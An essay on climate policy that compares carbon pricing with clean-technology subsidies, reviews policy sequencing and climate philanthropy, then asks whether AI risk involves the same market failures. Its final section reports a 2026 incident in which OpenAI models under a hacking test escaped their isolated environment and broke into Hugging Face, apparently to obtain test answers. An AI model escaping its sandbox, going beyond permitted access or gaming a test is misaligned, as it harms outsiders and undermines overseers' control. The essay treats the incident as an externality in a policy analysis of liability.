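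The outcome therefore depends on how much clean research slows, which is hard to measure. Clean energy inventors sell to the whole world, and Chinese and European demand for solar panels did not depend on American gas prices. A model of the American electricity sector alone could exaggerate the damage if foreign markets kept clean research going. But countries that copied the American switch to gas would have weakened foreign demand for clean technology too. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the Inflation Reduction Act could help the United States avoid getting stuck with fossil fuels, although Congress has since repealed part of it.

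### What a carbon price changes

Putting technology first is most likely to backfire if the fuel is cheap to extract and the clean substitute arrives late, or if the new technology mainly competes with cleaner ones. In the first case, combining a carbon price with a substitute can achieve what neither achieves alone. If the owners in the earlier example, who extract 100 units for free, must pay a tax of 60 per unit in both periods, the tax affects them in the same way as an extraction cost of 60 per unit.

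| Policy | Fuel sold in first period | Total fuel sold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 100 |
| Tax of 60 | 50 | 100 |
| Substitute at 55 in second period | 70 | 100 |
| Both | 60 | 60 |

The tax alone mainly reduces the owners' profits, because they would rather accept a lower price than leave the fuel unsold. The substitute alone makes them sell sooner. With both, the fuel cannot compete in the second period, and 40 units stay in the ground.

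The tax has to be large and start early. With the same substitute, a tax of 20 in both periods lowers first-period sales only from 70 to 68 and does not change the total. If the same tax starts only in the second period, owners sell 88 units in the first to avoid it. Sinn showed that a tax per unit leaves the timing of extraction unchanged if it grows at the rate owners use to discount future profits. A slower-growing tax delays extraction, and a faster-growing one speeds it up. He therefore favoured a constant tax per unit of carbon over one that starts low and rises quickly. The tax also has to cover most buyers, because if only some countries charge it, the price of fuel falls and other countries buy more.

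A carbon price would also have kept the benefits of the gas boom while protecting clean research. At $20 a tonne, gas power in the example costs $33 and coal power $50, so power companies still switch from coal to gas. Wind becomes the cheapest source once it costs less than $33, which is an easier target than the $30 it had to beat before the boom.

When clean technology cuts emissions by less than expected, a carbon price cuts them further. Suppose fuel costs 60 to extract and a substitute will later be available at a price of 55. The substitute lowers total fuel use from 100 to 60 but raises first-period use by about 10. A tax of 10 in the first period removes that increase and lowers total use to 50. A fuel tax can also cancel direct rebound. If a driver's new car uses half as much petrol but petrol costs twice as much, the fuel cost per kilometre is unchanged, so the driver has no reason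 to drive more.

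## Does supporting clean technology first make later climate regulation easier?

Clean technology cuts emissions more reliably alongside a carbon price, but subsidies are much easier to pass. Policy sequencing means choosing the order of policies so that earlier ones make later, stricter ones feasible. If it works, a government that cannot pass a carbon price now can improve its chances of passing one later by subsidising clean energy.

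Jonas Meckling, Nina Kelsey, Eric Biber and John Zysman argued in *Science* in 2015 that supporting clean technology first makes later climate regulation easier. Grist's *Want a global carbon price?* quotes their claim that offering economic benefits builds support for climate policy in a way that penalising polluters does not. Clean energy companies lobby for stricter policy, which helps them grow and lobby harder. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* credits Kelsey with naming this loop the "green spiral".

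By 2013, 54 countries and regions had adopted a carbon price. Meckling and his co-authors found that nearly two-thirds of them already had a renewables quota or a feed-in tariff, which guarantees producers a price for renewable power. The Carbon Tax Center's *Will Renewables Tip the U.S. into Taxing Carbon?* (2015) objected that these policies may have come first without being necessary for a carbon price. More than a third of the 54 adopted a carbon price without first having either policy.

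### How early support could help

When clean technology is cheaper, a carbon price costs polluters less. In the earlier coal plant example, a $50 tax cuts emissions by half and costs the owner $37.5 million a year, including the tax payments. If research halves the cost of every cut, a $25 tax achieves the same reduction and costs the owner half as much.

Subsidies also create companies that stand to gain from climate policy, which can lobby against those that stand to lose. Opponents may weaken as they lose customers, or change sides, as when a power company buys wind farms. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization*, emphasised lower costs and new interest groups as ways that early support can ease later regulation. They also warned that subsidised companies could capture excessive profits and that governments could find poor policies hard to reverse.

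Running a subsidy programme also teaches officials about the industry, gives them data on it and may equip them to run a carbon market. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017) gave this as one reason for sequencing in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*. By their standard, a convincing case has to show that a barrier existed, how an earlier policy helped to remove it, and that a stricter policy followed as a result.

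### Germany's feed-in tariffs

Germany adopted its first feed-in law in 1991 and a much more generous one in 2000. The 2000 law guaranteed renewable producers a fixed price for many years and did not limit how much they could build. Solar power needed support of about €500 per megawatt-hour at the time. By 2017, large solar plants cost about €70 per megawatt-hour. (Pahle and colleagues print €7, apparently a slip in converting 7 cents per kWh.)

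Germany raised its renewables target as costs fell. In the early 2000s it aimed to get 20 percent of its electricity from renewables by 2020. It later raised that to 30 percent, and then added a target of at least 80 percent by 2050. Pahle and colleagues thought cheaper renewables were very likely essential to adding the 2050 target, though the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011 also changed German energy policy.

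The tariffs nearly became too expensive to keep. Consumers paid for them through a surcharge on electricity, which rose from €35.9 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.7 in 2013. After public criticism, the government changed the scheme in 2014, and in 2017 it began using auctions to set the level of support. It also exempted more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of Germany's electricity, from some or all of the surcharge. These exemptions helped the government deal with industrial opponents, but other consumers had to cover the cost.

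The link to carbon pricing is weaker. The European Union adopted its carbon market in 2003, three years after the generous tariffs began, when solar power was still extremely expensive, so cheap renewables cannot explain that decision. They may help explain why the EU later tightened the market. The cap originally fell each year by 1.74 percent of a fixed baseline, which the EU raised to 2.2 percent from 2021 and 4.3 percent from 2024. An allowance cost about €5 in mid-2017 and briefly more than €100 in February 2023.

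German feed-in tariffs helped make solar power cheap, which made a stricter emissions cap easier to meet. It is less clear that the companies they supported were the reason politicians tightened the cap. Germany's wind manufacturers became world leaders, but its solar manufacturers declined sharply as production moved abroad.

The best evidence from Germany concerns its government ministries. The environment ministry, founded in 1986 after the Chernobyl accident, had little experience of energy policy until it took charge of the 1991 feed-in law. It used what its staff had learned to design the 2000 law, and from 2003 it led Germany's work on the European carbon market. Responsibility for renewables moved to the environment ministry in 2002, which also removed an opponent inside the government, because the economics ministry had traditionally favoured established energy companies.

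### California's standards and cap

California started with regulation rather than subsidies. In 2002, the state ordered cuts in greenhouse gas emissions from new cars and adopted a renewables quota. Its Air Resources Board already had decades of experience with air pollution. A 2006 law set a binding limit on the state's total emissions, and a cap with tradable permits took effect in 2013. The state also raised the renewables quota from 20 to 33 percent, and in 2015 to 50 percent by 2030.

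The clearest sign of a green spiral came in 2010, when opponents tried to suspend the 2006 law through a ballot initiative. Renewable energy companies and other green businesses were prominent in defending the law, and voters rejected the initiative. This comes closer to meeting the standard than anything in the German case, because the companies acted against a specific threat to the regulation. It is evidence that a clean industry can protect a climate law, which may be easier than passing one.

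The cap fits the theory less well. Pahle and colleagues found that it came from a recommendation by a team of state officials who wanted a market covering several sectors, not from a crisis over the cost of earlier policies. They described the cap as a case of policy spreading to new sectors rather than becoming stricter. California extended it in 2017 and again in 2025, and it now runs to 2045. The 2017 extension won some Republican votes, but it also gave industry generous free permits.

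### Fifteen countries with carbon prices

*Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) looked for the same pattern in 15 large economies that had adopted a national carbon price by 2020. It divided climate policies into eight types, such as regulations, subsidies and carbon pricing, and recorded when each country first used each type in each of six sectors. Carbon pricing tended to come last in 12 of the 15 countries.

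Linsenmeier and colleagues then counted how many of the 48 possible combinations of policy type and sector each country had used. Countries had used an average of 29.5 when they adopted a carbon price, about 11 more than randomly chosen countries that had no carbon price in the same year. Countries with more policies also tended to start with a higher carbon price, but this result was less reliable.

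If the order were random, carbon pricing would come last in about two of the 15 countries. The actual number, 12, is far too high to be chance, but it may show only that carbon pricing is the hardest policy to pass. A government that cares about the climate will adopt many policies and eventually reach the hardest one, even if the earlier policies did nothing to help. The link between the number of policies and carbon pricing weakened when the researchers adjusted for national characteristics such as income and fossil fuel reserves. They noted that a government planning a carbon price might adopt other policies to prepare for it, and they did not claim that the link was necessarily causal.

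The choice of countries also favours sequencing. Five of the 15 are Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Britain, which all adopted carbon pricing through the same EU decision. The study leaves out Finland, Poland, Norway, Sweden and Denmark because records of their other policies were incomplete. All five adopted carbon taxes between 1990 and 1992. Denmark already had a wind industry, but the other four had hardly any wind or solar power, so they are the countries most likely to contradict the theory.

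### What happens to the carbon price after years of subsidies

Historical cases cannot show what it costs to wait, because no country has yet eliminated its emissions. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, used a detailed model of the American energy system to compare starting with a carbon price and starting with subsidies. Wei Peng of Princeton University summarised the results in an article, *What About Emissions?*

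The table shows the carbon price needed in 2050 to keep cumulative emissions the same as when the government starts with a carbon price and cuts emissions by 80 percent by 2050. The model moves in five-year steps, and the dates come from Peng (2026), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Long-Term, Deep Decarbonization*.

| Policy | Subsidies | Carbon price | Carbon price needed in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
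| Carbon price only | None | 2025 to 2050 | Baseline |
| Subsidies, then an early switch | 2020 to 2030 | 2035 to 2050 | 11% higher |
| Subsidies, then a late switch | 2020 to 2040 | 2045 to 2050 | Up to 40% higher |
| Interrupted subsidies, then a late switch | 2020, then 2030 to 2040 | 2045 to 2050 | 67% higher |

Subsidies work well at first, reducing emissions by 32 percent between 2015 and 2030, or by 24 percent if the government interrupts them. But they do little to reduce oil and gas use, and each further dollar achieves less as the technology matures. In the model's main scenarios, subsidies cannot cut emissions by 80 percent by mid-century without a carbon price, although the University of California, San Diego's account of the study (Christine Clark's *How Climate Policies that Incentivize and Penalize Can Drive the Clean Energy Transition*) gives the impression that consistent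 subsidies could achieve this.

These results weaken the argument that subsidies make later regulation easier by lowering costs. Ten years of subsidies make clean technology cheaper, but the later carbon price has to be higher because there is less time to achieve the same total emissions reduction. Faster innovation lowers the price needed. Without it, the case for starting with subsidies has to be political, and the model does not include politics. Its governments switch to a carbon price on schedule, whether or not clean energy companies have become powerful enough to help pass one.

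An 11 percent higher price would be a small sacrifice if ten years of subsidies made an otherwise impossible policy likely. Peng therefore considers subsidies a reasonable place to start, provided they last and the government prepares for the next stage. She calls the Inflation Reduction Act an incomplete sequence because its subsidies did not last and no carbon price followed.

### The repeal of 2025

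The Act was a good opportunity for a green spiral. The Roosevelt Institute's *Industrial Policy Synergies* had argued that a spiral needs a lasting bipartisan coalition, and most of the new factories were in Republican-held districts. If local jobs create support for climate policy, the Republicans representing those districts should have defended the Act.

In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter asking their colleagues to protect the energy tax credits. But in July, the House voted 218 to 214 to pass a large tax and spending bill that repealed many of them. Only two Republicans voted against the bill, so at least 19 of the 21 signers voted for it. The vote is an imperfect measure of what they thought of the credits, because the bill also extended tax cuts that nearly all Republicans wanted.

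| Credit | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Electric cars | Ended it after September 2025 |
| Home solar panels and heat pumps | Ended it after December 2025 |
| Wind and solar farms | Required them to start construction by July 2026 or operate by the end of 2027 |
| Solar component factories | Kept it |
| Nuclear power, grid batteries and carbon capture | Kept it into the 2030s |

The credits that survived mostly go to companies with large, immovable investments, while those for car buyers and homeowners ended quickly. The lobbying argument predicts this, since a few factory owners can organise more easily than millions of car buyers. *Laying Green Groundwork* (Driscoll 2025) noted the contrast between the cuts for solar power and the continued support for solar manufacturing. Senators from Iowa, which gets more than half its electricity from wind, also helped win developers more time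 to start construction.

The new industries had some influence, but they used it to keep their own subsidies. Carbon capture and nuclear power also had supporters long before the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, so the Act only partly explains why their subsidies survived. After the 2025 law ending the electric car credit passed, sales reached a record in the credit's last months and then fell sharply. Companies cancelled tens of billions of dollars of planned clean energy factories in 2025, some before the vote, which left fewer companies to lobby for climate policy.

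Three years may have been too short for a fair test. Many of the factories were unfinished, and Germany had taken twenty years to get from its first feed-in law to its 80 percent target. But the theory can't be tested if its supporters count every success as evidence for it and dismiss every failure as an incomplete sequence. They would need to say in advance how long the subsidies must last and how large the industry must become.

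Driscoll still wants Congress to restore the Act in full before it tries a carbon price, because Americans depend more on fossil fuels than people in other rich countries. Americans drive about twice as far and pay about half as much for petrol. A carbon price of $50 a tonne adds about 44 cents to a gallon, which is 15 percent of the $2.91 American price he gives and 7 percent of the $5.95 average elsewhere. This is a good reason to expect resistance to a carbon price, but it isn't evidence that subsidies would overcome that resistance.

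### Do subsidised companies want a carbon price?

A clean energy company may prefer its subsidy to a carbon price. In the earlier electricity example, wind power costs $60 per megawatt-hour, while gas power costs $40 and emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2. If gas sets the market price, a wind company with a $25 subsidy earns $65 and makes a profit. A carbon price of $20 a tonne raises the market price only to $48, so without the subsidy the company would lose money. The carbon price would have to be $62.50 a tonne to make up for losing the subsidy. The company therefore has good reason to support a carbon price in addition to its subsidy, but to oppose one that replaces it.

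Pahle and colleagues reported anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewables industry had become a significant opponent of replacing its subsidies with stricter carbon pricing. A government could reduce this problem by writing an end date into the subsidy from the start, before the industry is large enough to resist.

Fossil fuel companies can also use the delay before a carbon price to organise against it. Subsidies leave most of their business in place, and after a long delay the carbon price has to force changes more quickly, which gives them more reason to oppose it. A weak carbon price can create new opponents of a stronger one. If it mainly replaces coal with gas, the owners of the new gas plants will resist the next increase.

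### How to tell a sequence from a coincidence

Pahle and colleagues chose Germany and California because they were among the most advanced in climate policy. Studying only successes makes almost any earlier policy look useful. A fair test would start with every government that subsidised clean energy and count how many later adopted strict regulation. It would include the United States, which introduced its wind tax credit in 1992 and still has no national carbon price, and Australia, whose 2001 renewables target outlasted its carbon tax.

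Researchers could also look for places that gained a clean industry for reasons unrelated to politics. Windy districts attract wind farms whatever their voters think about the climate, and some counties narrowly beat others for a battery factory. If legislators from the places that gained the industry become more likely to vote for carbon pricing, and not just for more subsidies, the industry probably caused the change. Lobbying records could show whether companies ask for different policies as they grow.

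Comparing countries could separate the effect of lower costs from the effect of lobbying, because solar panels are now cheap everywhere but only a few countries have large solar manufacturers. If lower costs matter more, countries that import their panels should also find regulation easier. If lobbying matters more, stricter policy should appear mainly where the manufacturers are. Linsenmeier and colleagues found that countries adopting a carbon price more recently had used fewer other policies first. This suggests that some countries benefit from technology that others paid to develop, although they may simply be copying their neighbours' policies.

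## How did climate philanthropy divide its money between technology and policy advocacy?

Foundations face a different choice between research and regulation than governments do. They can fund research, but they can't set a carbon price or a national research budget. They can only pay people to campaign for these policies, and the campaigns may fail.

Foundations and individual donors gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to climate change mitigation in 2024, about 2.1 percent of all philanthropic giving, according to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026). ClimateWorks is an American organisation that passes money from large foundations to climate groups. The estimate's range is wide because individual donations are hard to track. *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) puts the foundations' share at $6 billion, including $840 million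 for clean electricity.

An earlier edition, *Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024), has a more detailed breakdown, which sorts $16.4 billion of foundation money from 2019 to 2023 into fifteen categories. Clean electricity and public engagement each received a little under $400 million a year. Governance, diplomacy and legal work received nearly $300 million, and sustainable finance a little over $200 million.

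These categories do not separate technology from policy. Clean electricity includes both building renewable power and reforming the rules for utilities. Innovation falls under "other strategies", along with air quality, health and lifestyles. Carbon pricing falls under sustainable finance, along with climate disclosure by companies and the creation of public banks.

### Three uses of the money

A foundation can develop technology itself, campaign for public spending on innovation, or campaign for regulation, so dividing the money only between technology and policy advocacy would be misleading even with better data.

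The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, develops technology directly. It has awarded $24 million to 129 research projects, according to Charity Navigator's *Climate Change Fund*. Philanthropy has also funded campaigns for regulation. For example, the MacArthur Foundation gave $3 million to the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, to support federal limits on power plant emissions (Nisbet 2018, *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*).

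Innovation advocacy tries to make governments spend more on new technology, or spend their money on it better. In 2025, Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, made $2 million in grants to the EFI Foundation, an energy policy group. Part of the work documented how staff shortages at the US Department of Energy were holding up billions of dollars of clean energy funding. In the economists' terms, this work supports subsidies, but the grants fund only advocacy, so they could count as either "technology" or "policy".

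### A plan built on carbon regulation

Six foundations paid for California Environmental Associates' *Design to Win* (2007), a plan that drew on advice from more than 150 experts. It estimated that the world had to cut annual emissions by 30 billion tonnes by 2030, about half of what it would otherwise emit, and that existing technologies could provide about 25 billion tonnes of the cut. If that was right, the main problem was getting people to use these technologies, which made regulation look more urgent than research.

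The consultants called carbon regulation the "top priority" for philanthropy. They expected a carbon price to encourage innovation too, but they didn't think it would be enough by itself. More than 30 percent of the necessary emissions cuts would cost more than the likely carbon price, and a price would not remove obstacles such as poor information or badly designed utility rules. So they also wanted building codes, appliance standards and similar policies for each sector.

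Their list of strategies included campaigning for more research funding, but their top three were a better international treaty, an American climate law and reliable data on emissions. They wanted to stop new coal plants and secure good climate policy in the first decade, and develop complete solutions later. The policy sequencing described in the previous section usually starts with technology instead.

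The consultants found that climate work received about $200 million a year, and they asked for roughly $600 million more. According to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics*, the foundation made the largest grant in its history in 2008, committing $500 million to help create ClimateWorks. Nisbet reports that the foundations behind the plan distributed more than $368 million between 2008 and 2011. Much of that money supported a US cap-and-trade bill, an international agreement and the closure of coal plants.

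### After the bill failed

After the cap-and-trade bill failed in 2010, critics drew different lessons. In post-mortems, they often blamed a top-down campaign that neglected grassroots groups, according to Inside Philanthropy's *With Federal Climate Action Back on the Table, How Will Funders Respond?* (2020). Other critics, whom Nisbet reviews, thought funders had put too much faith in carbon pricing and renewables. They wanted more public spending on innovation, and more support for nuclear power and carbon capture, which many conservatives favoured. Others objected to choosing a few solutions in advance and recommended spreading grants across many organisations and strategies.

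We can't tell from one failed bill which of them was right. The opposition also had money, with libertarian foundations giving more than $550 million during the 2000s to think tanks and conservative groups that opposed most government regulation, including climate policy.

Nisbet then classified 2,502 grants, worth $556.7 million, that 19 foundations made for American climate and energy work between 2011 and 2015. The table shows the purposes most relevant to the choice between technology and policy.

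| Main purpose of the grants | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting a carbon tax or cap-and-trade | $0.7 million | 0.1% |
| Promoting or defending federal emissions rules | $5.4 million | 1.0% |
| Promoting government or private investment in clean energy | $0.7 million | 0.1% |
| Research on renewables and efficiency | $8.8 million | 1.6% |
| Promoting renewables and efficiency in other ways | $130.8 million | 23.5% |
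| Communication, media and mobilisation | $139.0 million | 25.0% |

The study found that a quarter of the money went to renewables and efficiency. Most of that quarter promoted the use of existing technology, and very little paid for developing technology. For example, $25.2 million went to helping low-income households and communities get renewable power and energy-saving improvements. Only $8.8 million went to research, some of which may have been on policy.

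The first and third rows could be too low because many grants had vague descriptions. Another $10.3 million went to climate policy in general. Even if all of it supported carbon pricing, pricing would have received only about 2 percent of the total. Innovation advocacy's share could be from 0.1 percent to almost 10 percent, because $52.2 million went to promoting clean energy in general.

Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities?* summarised the study as showing that large foundations kept to their 2007 plan after 2010. That fits their support for renewables and efficiency, but not their approach to carbon pricing, which was central to the plan. They had moved from carbon pricing toward federal rules, state and city projects, and public campaigns.

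Nisbet's study has no ClimateWorks data for 2012 to 2014. It also leaves out the Sea Change Foundation, one of the funders behind the 2007 plan, because the foundation published too little about its grants. Nisbet wrote that 20 organisations received more than half of the money, but the amounts he lists for them add up to 41 percent.

### Which technologies did funders leave out?

Funders also chose between technologies. Gunther (2018) pointed out in *Philanthropy, groupthink, and climate change* that none of the grants promoted nuclear energy or tried to reduce its cost. Carbon capture and cleaner natural gas received 2 percent of the money, according to Grist's *We know what the Kochs want. What about major foundations?*. Grist adds that some foundations later broadened their support. Hewlett, for instance, gave $850,000 to a group working on energy innovation.

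This resembles the problem of a government that backs one design too heavily. The fall in solar and battery costs makes the funders' choice look better than it did in 2010, when many experts doubted that renewables could replace fossil fuels. But it doesn't show that ignoring the alternatives was wise, because funders could not have known that costs would fall so far, and power available at any hour would still be useful.

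### The case for innovation advocacy

Founders Pledge and Giving Green, which recommend climate charities to donors, have supported innovation advocacy. The usual argument is that a small grant can influence a much larger public budget, and that a technology that becomes cheap in one country can spread to others, even those with no climate policy. Both organizations have recommended Clean Air Task Force, an American group that works on a wide range of technologies and regulations, including geothermal energy and methane limits. It was already the tenth-largest recipient in Nisbet's study, with $8.5 million.

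Founders Pledge also looks for grants that help most when other efforts fail. Its *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025) describes investing in solutions that work in several possible futures and do best where progress is most needed. For example, cheap clean technology could help most if governments fail to regulate emissions.

However, this hedge can fail. In the first coal plant example, research was not worth its cost under a weak tax. Innovation protects against weak regulation only if clean technology becomes cheap enough for people to choose it without much help. Solar power has reached that point in many places, but carbon capture adds to the cost of a power plant and will probably always need regulation or a subsidy.

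Estimates of what innovation advocacy costs per tonne of avoided emissions are very uncertain, because they multiply several numbers that nobody can measure. For example, a $2 million grant might slightly raise the chance that a government will add $1 billion to its clean energy research budget, but the size of that increase is unknown.

| | Cautious | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the chance of success | 0.1 points | 1 point | 5 points |
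| Emissions avoided by $1 billion of research | 20 million tonnes | 100 million tonnes | 500 million tonnes |
| Expected emissions avoided by the grant | 20,000 tonnes | 1 million tonnes | 25 million tonnes |
| Cost to the donor per tonne | $100 | $2 | $0.08 |

None of these assumptions is absurd, but the highest cost per tonne is 1,250 times the lowest. The calculation also leaves out public spending, which the grant would be expected to increase by $10 million in the middle case. Including that raises the cost from $2 to $12 a tonne.

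Founders Pledge supports other climate work as well as innovation. Its *This Moment in Climate Action* responds to uncertainty with "robust diversification". For the United States, it lists innovation policy alongside faster permits for energy projects and clean power available at any hour.

### When a large donor leaves

Breakthrough Energy, which Bill Gates founded in 2015, had a venture fund that invested in clean energy companies and a policy staff that campaigned for government support. In March 2025, it closed its policy operation but kept the venture fund. Founders Pledge then gave $3.5 million to launch a new group, the Innovation Initiative, and was its main funder. Founders Pledge granted $40 million in total that year and planned to grant at least as much in 2026.

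A single donor's decision can change how climate philanthropy divides its money. In 2020, Jeff Bezos committed $10 billion to climate and nature over ten years. His first $1.4 billion of grants exceeded what ClimateWorks had given in 14 years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can Climate Change Be Stopped*. The overall split therefore reflects a few donors' preferences more than any collective judgement about what works.

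### Was carbon pricing a losing bet?

The failure of the 2010 bill doesn't prove that supporting it was a mistake. Suppose funders spent $200 million on a bill that would have avoided 5 billion tonnes of emissions. If their money raised its chance of passing by 5 percentage points, they could expect to avoid 250 million tonnes at 80 cents a tonne, which is less than the middle estimate for innovation advocacy. If it raised the chance by only 0.1 points, the cost was $40 a tonne, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

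Judging the strategy by this one bill also leaves out much of the spending. After 2008, ClimateWorks took in $1.3 billion and the Energy Foundation, which also passes on money from other foundations, took in $940 million. Much of this money went overseas, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change*. Carbon pricing also had successes in the United States. In 2010, Californians voted to keep their state's climate law, which community groups had helped to defend with support from funders.

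The critics have a better case against relying on a single national bill. A cap-and-trade bill that narrowly fails cuts no emissions, whereas a campaign for renewables quotas in thirty states can lose in half of them and still cut some. This is a reason to spread the money over more campaigns, some of which can still be for carbon pricing.

### Was technology funding too small to matter?

The research grants in Nisbet's study averaged about $1.8 million a year. The US government proposed spending about $1.3 billion on climate-related energy research in 2004 alone, more than 700 times as much. Private investment is also far larger than philanthropy. Investors put $40.5 billion into climate technology companies in 2025, according to *Global climate tech investment grows in 2025* (McDonnell, 2026). Total spending on climate projects passed $2 trillion in 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Global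 climate finance tops $2 trillion for first time*, so the $6 billion from foundations was about 0.3 percent of the total.

Philanthropic research grants were therefore probably too small to affect the cost of solar panels or batteries. They can matter more in a field with few other funders. The Good Food Institute's research projects later attracted $75 million from other sources, three times what the institute had given them, though good projects might have received some of that money anyway.

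The same comparison favours advocacy only if advocacy works. A $2 million grant can influence a billion-dollar budget, but many other people are also trying to influence that budget, and some want to cut it.

### What did the grants cause?

The Beyond Coal campaign, which the Sierra Club ran with foundation money, is one of the most cited successes. Bridgespan's *Winning on Climate Change* credits it with helping to retire about two-thirds of American coal plants. However, Nisbet notes that cheap shale gas made older coal plants too expensive to run, so some would have closed anyway.

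The emissions a campaign avoids depend on how much longer the plant would have run without it. If the owner was about to close the plant anyway, the campaign avoids none. The coal plant in the earlier examples emits a million tonnes a year. If gas power with 40 percent of its emissions replaces it, each year of earlier closure avoids 600,000 tonnes. Closing the plant three years earlier avoids 1.8 million tonnes, and closing it twenty years earlier avoids 12 million.

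Electric cars raise the same problem on a larger scale. The Drive Electric Campaign, a group of funders and more than 240 partner organisations, wanted zero-emission cars to reach an average of 15 percent of sales across China, the United States, Europe and India. Esmaeili and colleagues report that sales reached the target in 2022, four years early. But batteries were getting cheaper and governments were subsidising electric cars, so reaching the target is weak evidence of the campaign's contribution.

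Bridgespan asked people to name successes, so its list leaves out campaigns that spent money and changed nothing. The funding totals include those campaigns but only show what donors paid for. Neither source can show whether moving a dollar from regulation to research, or the reverse, would have cut emissions further. Funders could learn more by recording, before a campaign starts, what they expect to happen without it, such as the date a coal plant's owner plans to close the plant. They could also compare similar states where they did and did not fund a campaign.

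## Does AI risk involve the same two market failures?

The climate results can guide an AI donor only if AI risk comes from similar market failures. Both failures seem to be present. Other people can bear part of the damage that a developer's AI systems cause, and rivals can use the safety research that the developer pays for. The evidence is better for the first failure, because there is a well-documented case from 2026.

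The donor is choosing between technical AI safety research and AI governance, which covers both the rules for AI and the work of establishing them. Some writers use "AI safety" for both research and governance. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for any measure that prevents accidents, misuse or other harm from AI.

| Climate model | Closest counterpart in AI |
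|---|---|
| Emitting a tonne of CO2 | Training, testing or releasing a risky system, with no common unit like the tonne |
| Climate damage | Harm to people outside the company, from a hacked business to a global catastrophe |
| Carbon price | None. Liability, fines and audits do part of its job |
| Clean research | AI safety research |
| Knowledge spillover | Rivals' use of a developer's safety findings |
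| Dirty sector | Powerful systems without adequate safeguards, and the research that improves them |
| Clean sector | Safer kinds of AI that could replace the risky ones, which hardly exist as a separate sector |

### Who pays when an AI system does damage?

Developers bear some of the cost of their mistakes. A customer whose coding assistant deletes the wrong files will switch to a competitor's, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent failures that customers notice. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) point out in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that competition to write better code may make AI more controllable, even if nobody intends it as safety work. But competition for customers gives developers much less reason to protect people who are not customers.

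In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced for the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. They escaped from their isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to early accounts, they were trying to get the answers to the test.

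Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* dates the start of the breach to about 11 July. Hugging Face detected it two or three days later and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July. The article quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who called the costs that such a test imposes on others "a classic externality".

Hugging Face had no part in the decision to run the test, but it had to contain the attack and review more than 17,000 recorded actions. The direct damage seems to have been small. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) counts at least four breaches by OpenAI's models but describes the data known to have been taken as fairly harmless. The case is good evidence that AI testing can impose costs on outsiders, but only weak evidence of how large those costs usually are.

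Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that some security researchers blamed a badly configured test environment. If they are right, preventing a repeat may be easier, but someone else's mistake still harmed Hugging Face.

Part of the commercial cost of an AI accident can also fall on rival developers. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation.

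### What stands in for a carbon price?

Liability comes closest, because a company that has to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it. In the United States, though, OpenAI might not have to pay for this breach. Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that OpenAI would be liable if an employee had broken in to cheat on an internal exercise, however carefully it had trained that employee. The law does not treat an AI system as an employee, so Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were negligent. Reducing the safeguards may have been reasonable given what OpenAI hoped to learn.

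Weil and Porcaro both favour strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. American courts already apply this rule to activities such as blasting with dynamite. Like a Pigouvian tax, strict liability gives the company a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Strict liability works less well for very large harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $10 billion. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay at most a tenth of the damage, so its own expected loss is only about $1 billion. Insurance could narrow the gap, but Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it may not have adequate cover (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

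Full liability may also be too much for ordinary harms. The economist Joshua Gans modelled a company that sells the same AI service to attackers, defenders and ordinary users. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), compensating victims weakens defence and raises attackers' profits, presumably because victims who expect to be paid take less care. Liability can also price out productive users. Bryan and Teodoridis add that developers do not capture all the benefits of their inventions, so making them pay for all the harm could lead to too little innovation.

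The other rules in force or on their way in late 2026 have a weaker connection to damage.

| Rule | Start | What developers face | Does the cost rise with the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US negligence law | Already applies | Compensation, if the victim proves carelessness | Yes, if the victim wins |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Fines since August 2026 | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and limits on market access | Only up to the cap |
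| California's frontier AI law | January 2026 | Publishing safety frameworks and reporting critical incidents | Not directly |
| Illinois's frontier AI law | Audits from 2028 | A yearly independent audit of compliance | Not directly |

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the European figures, and *United States* (Tam) gives the American dates. For a developer with €50 billion in turnover, the EU's 3 percent cap is €1.5 billion, whether an accident does €2 billion or €200 billion of damage.

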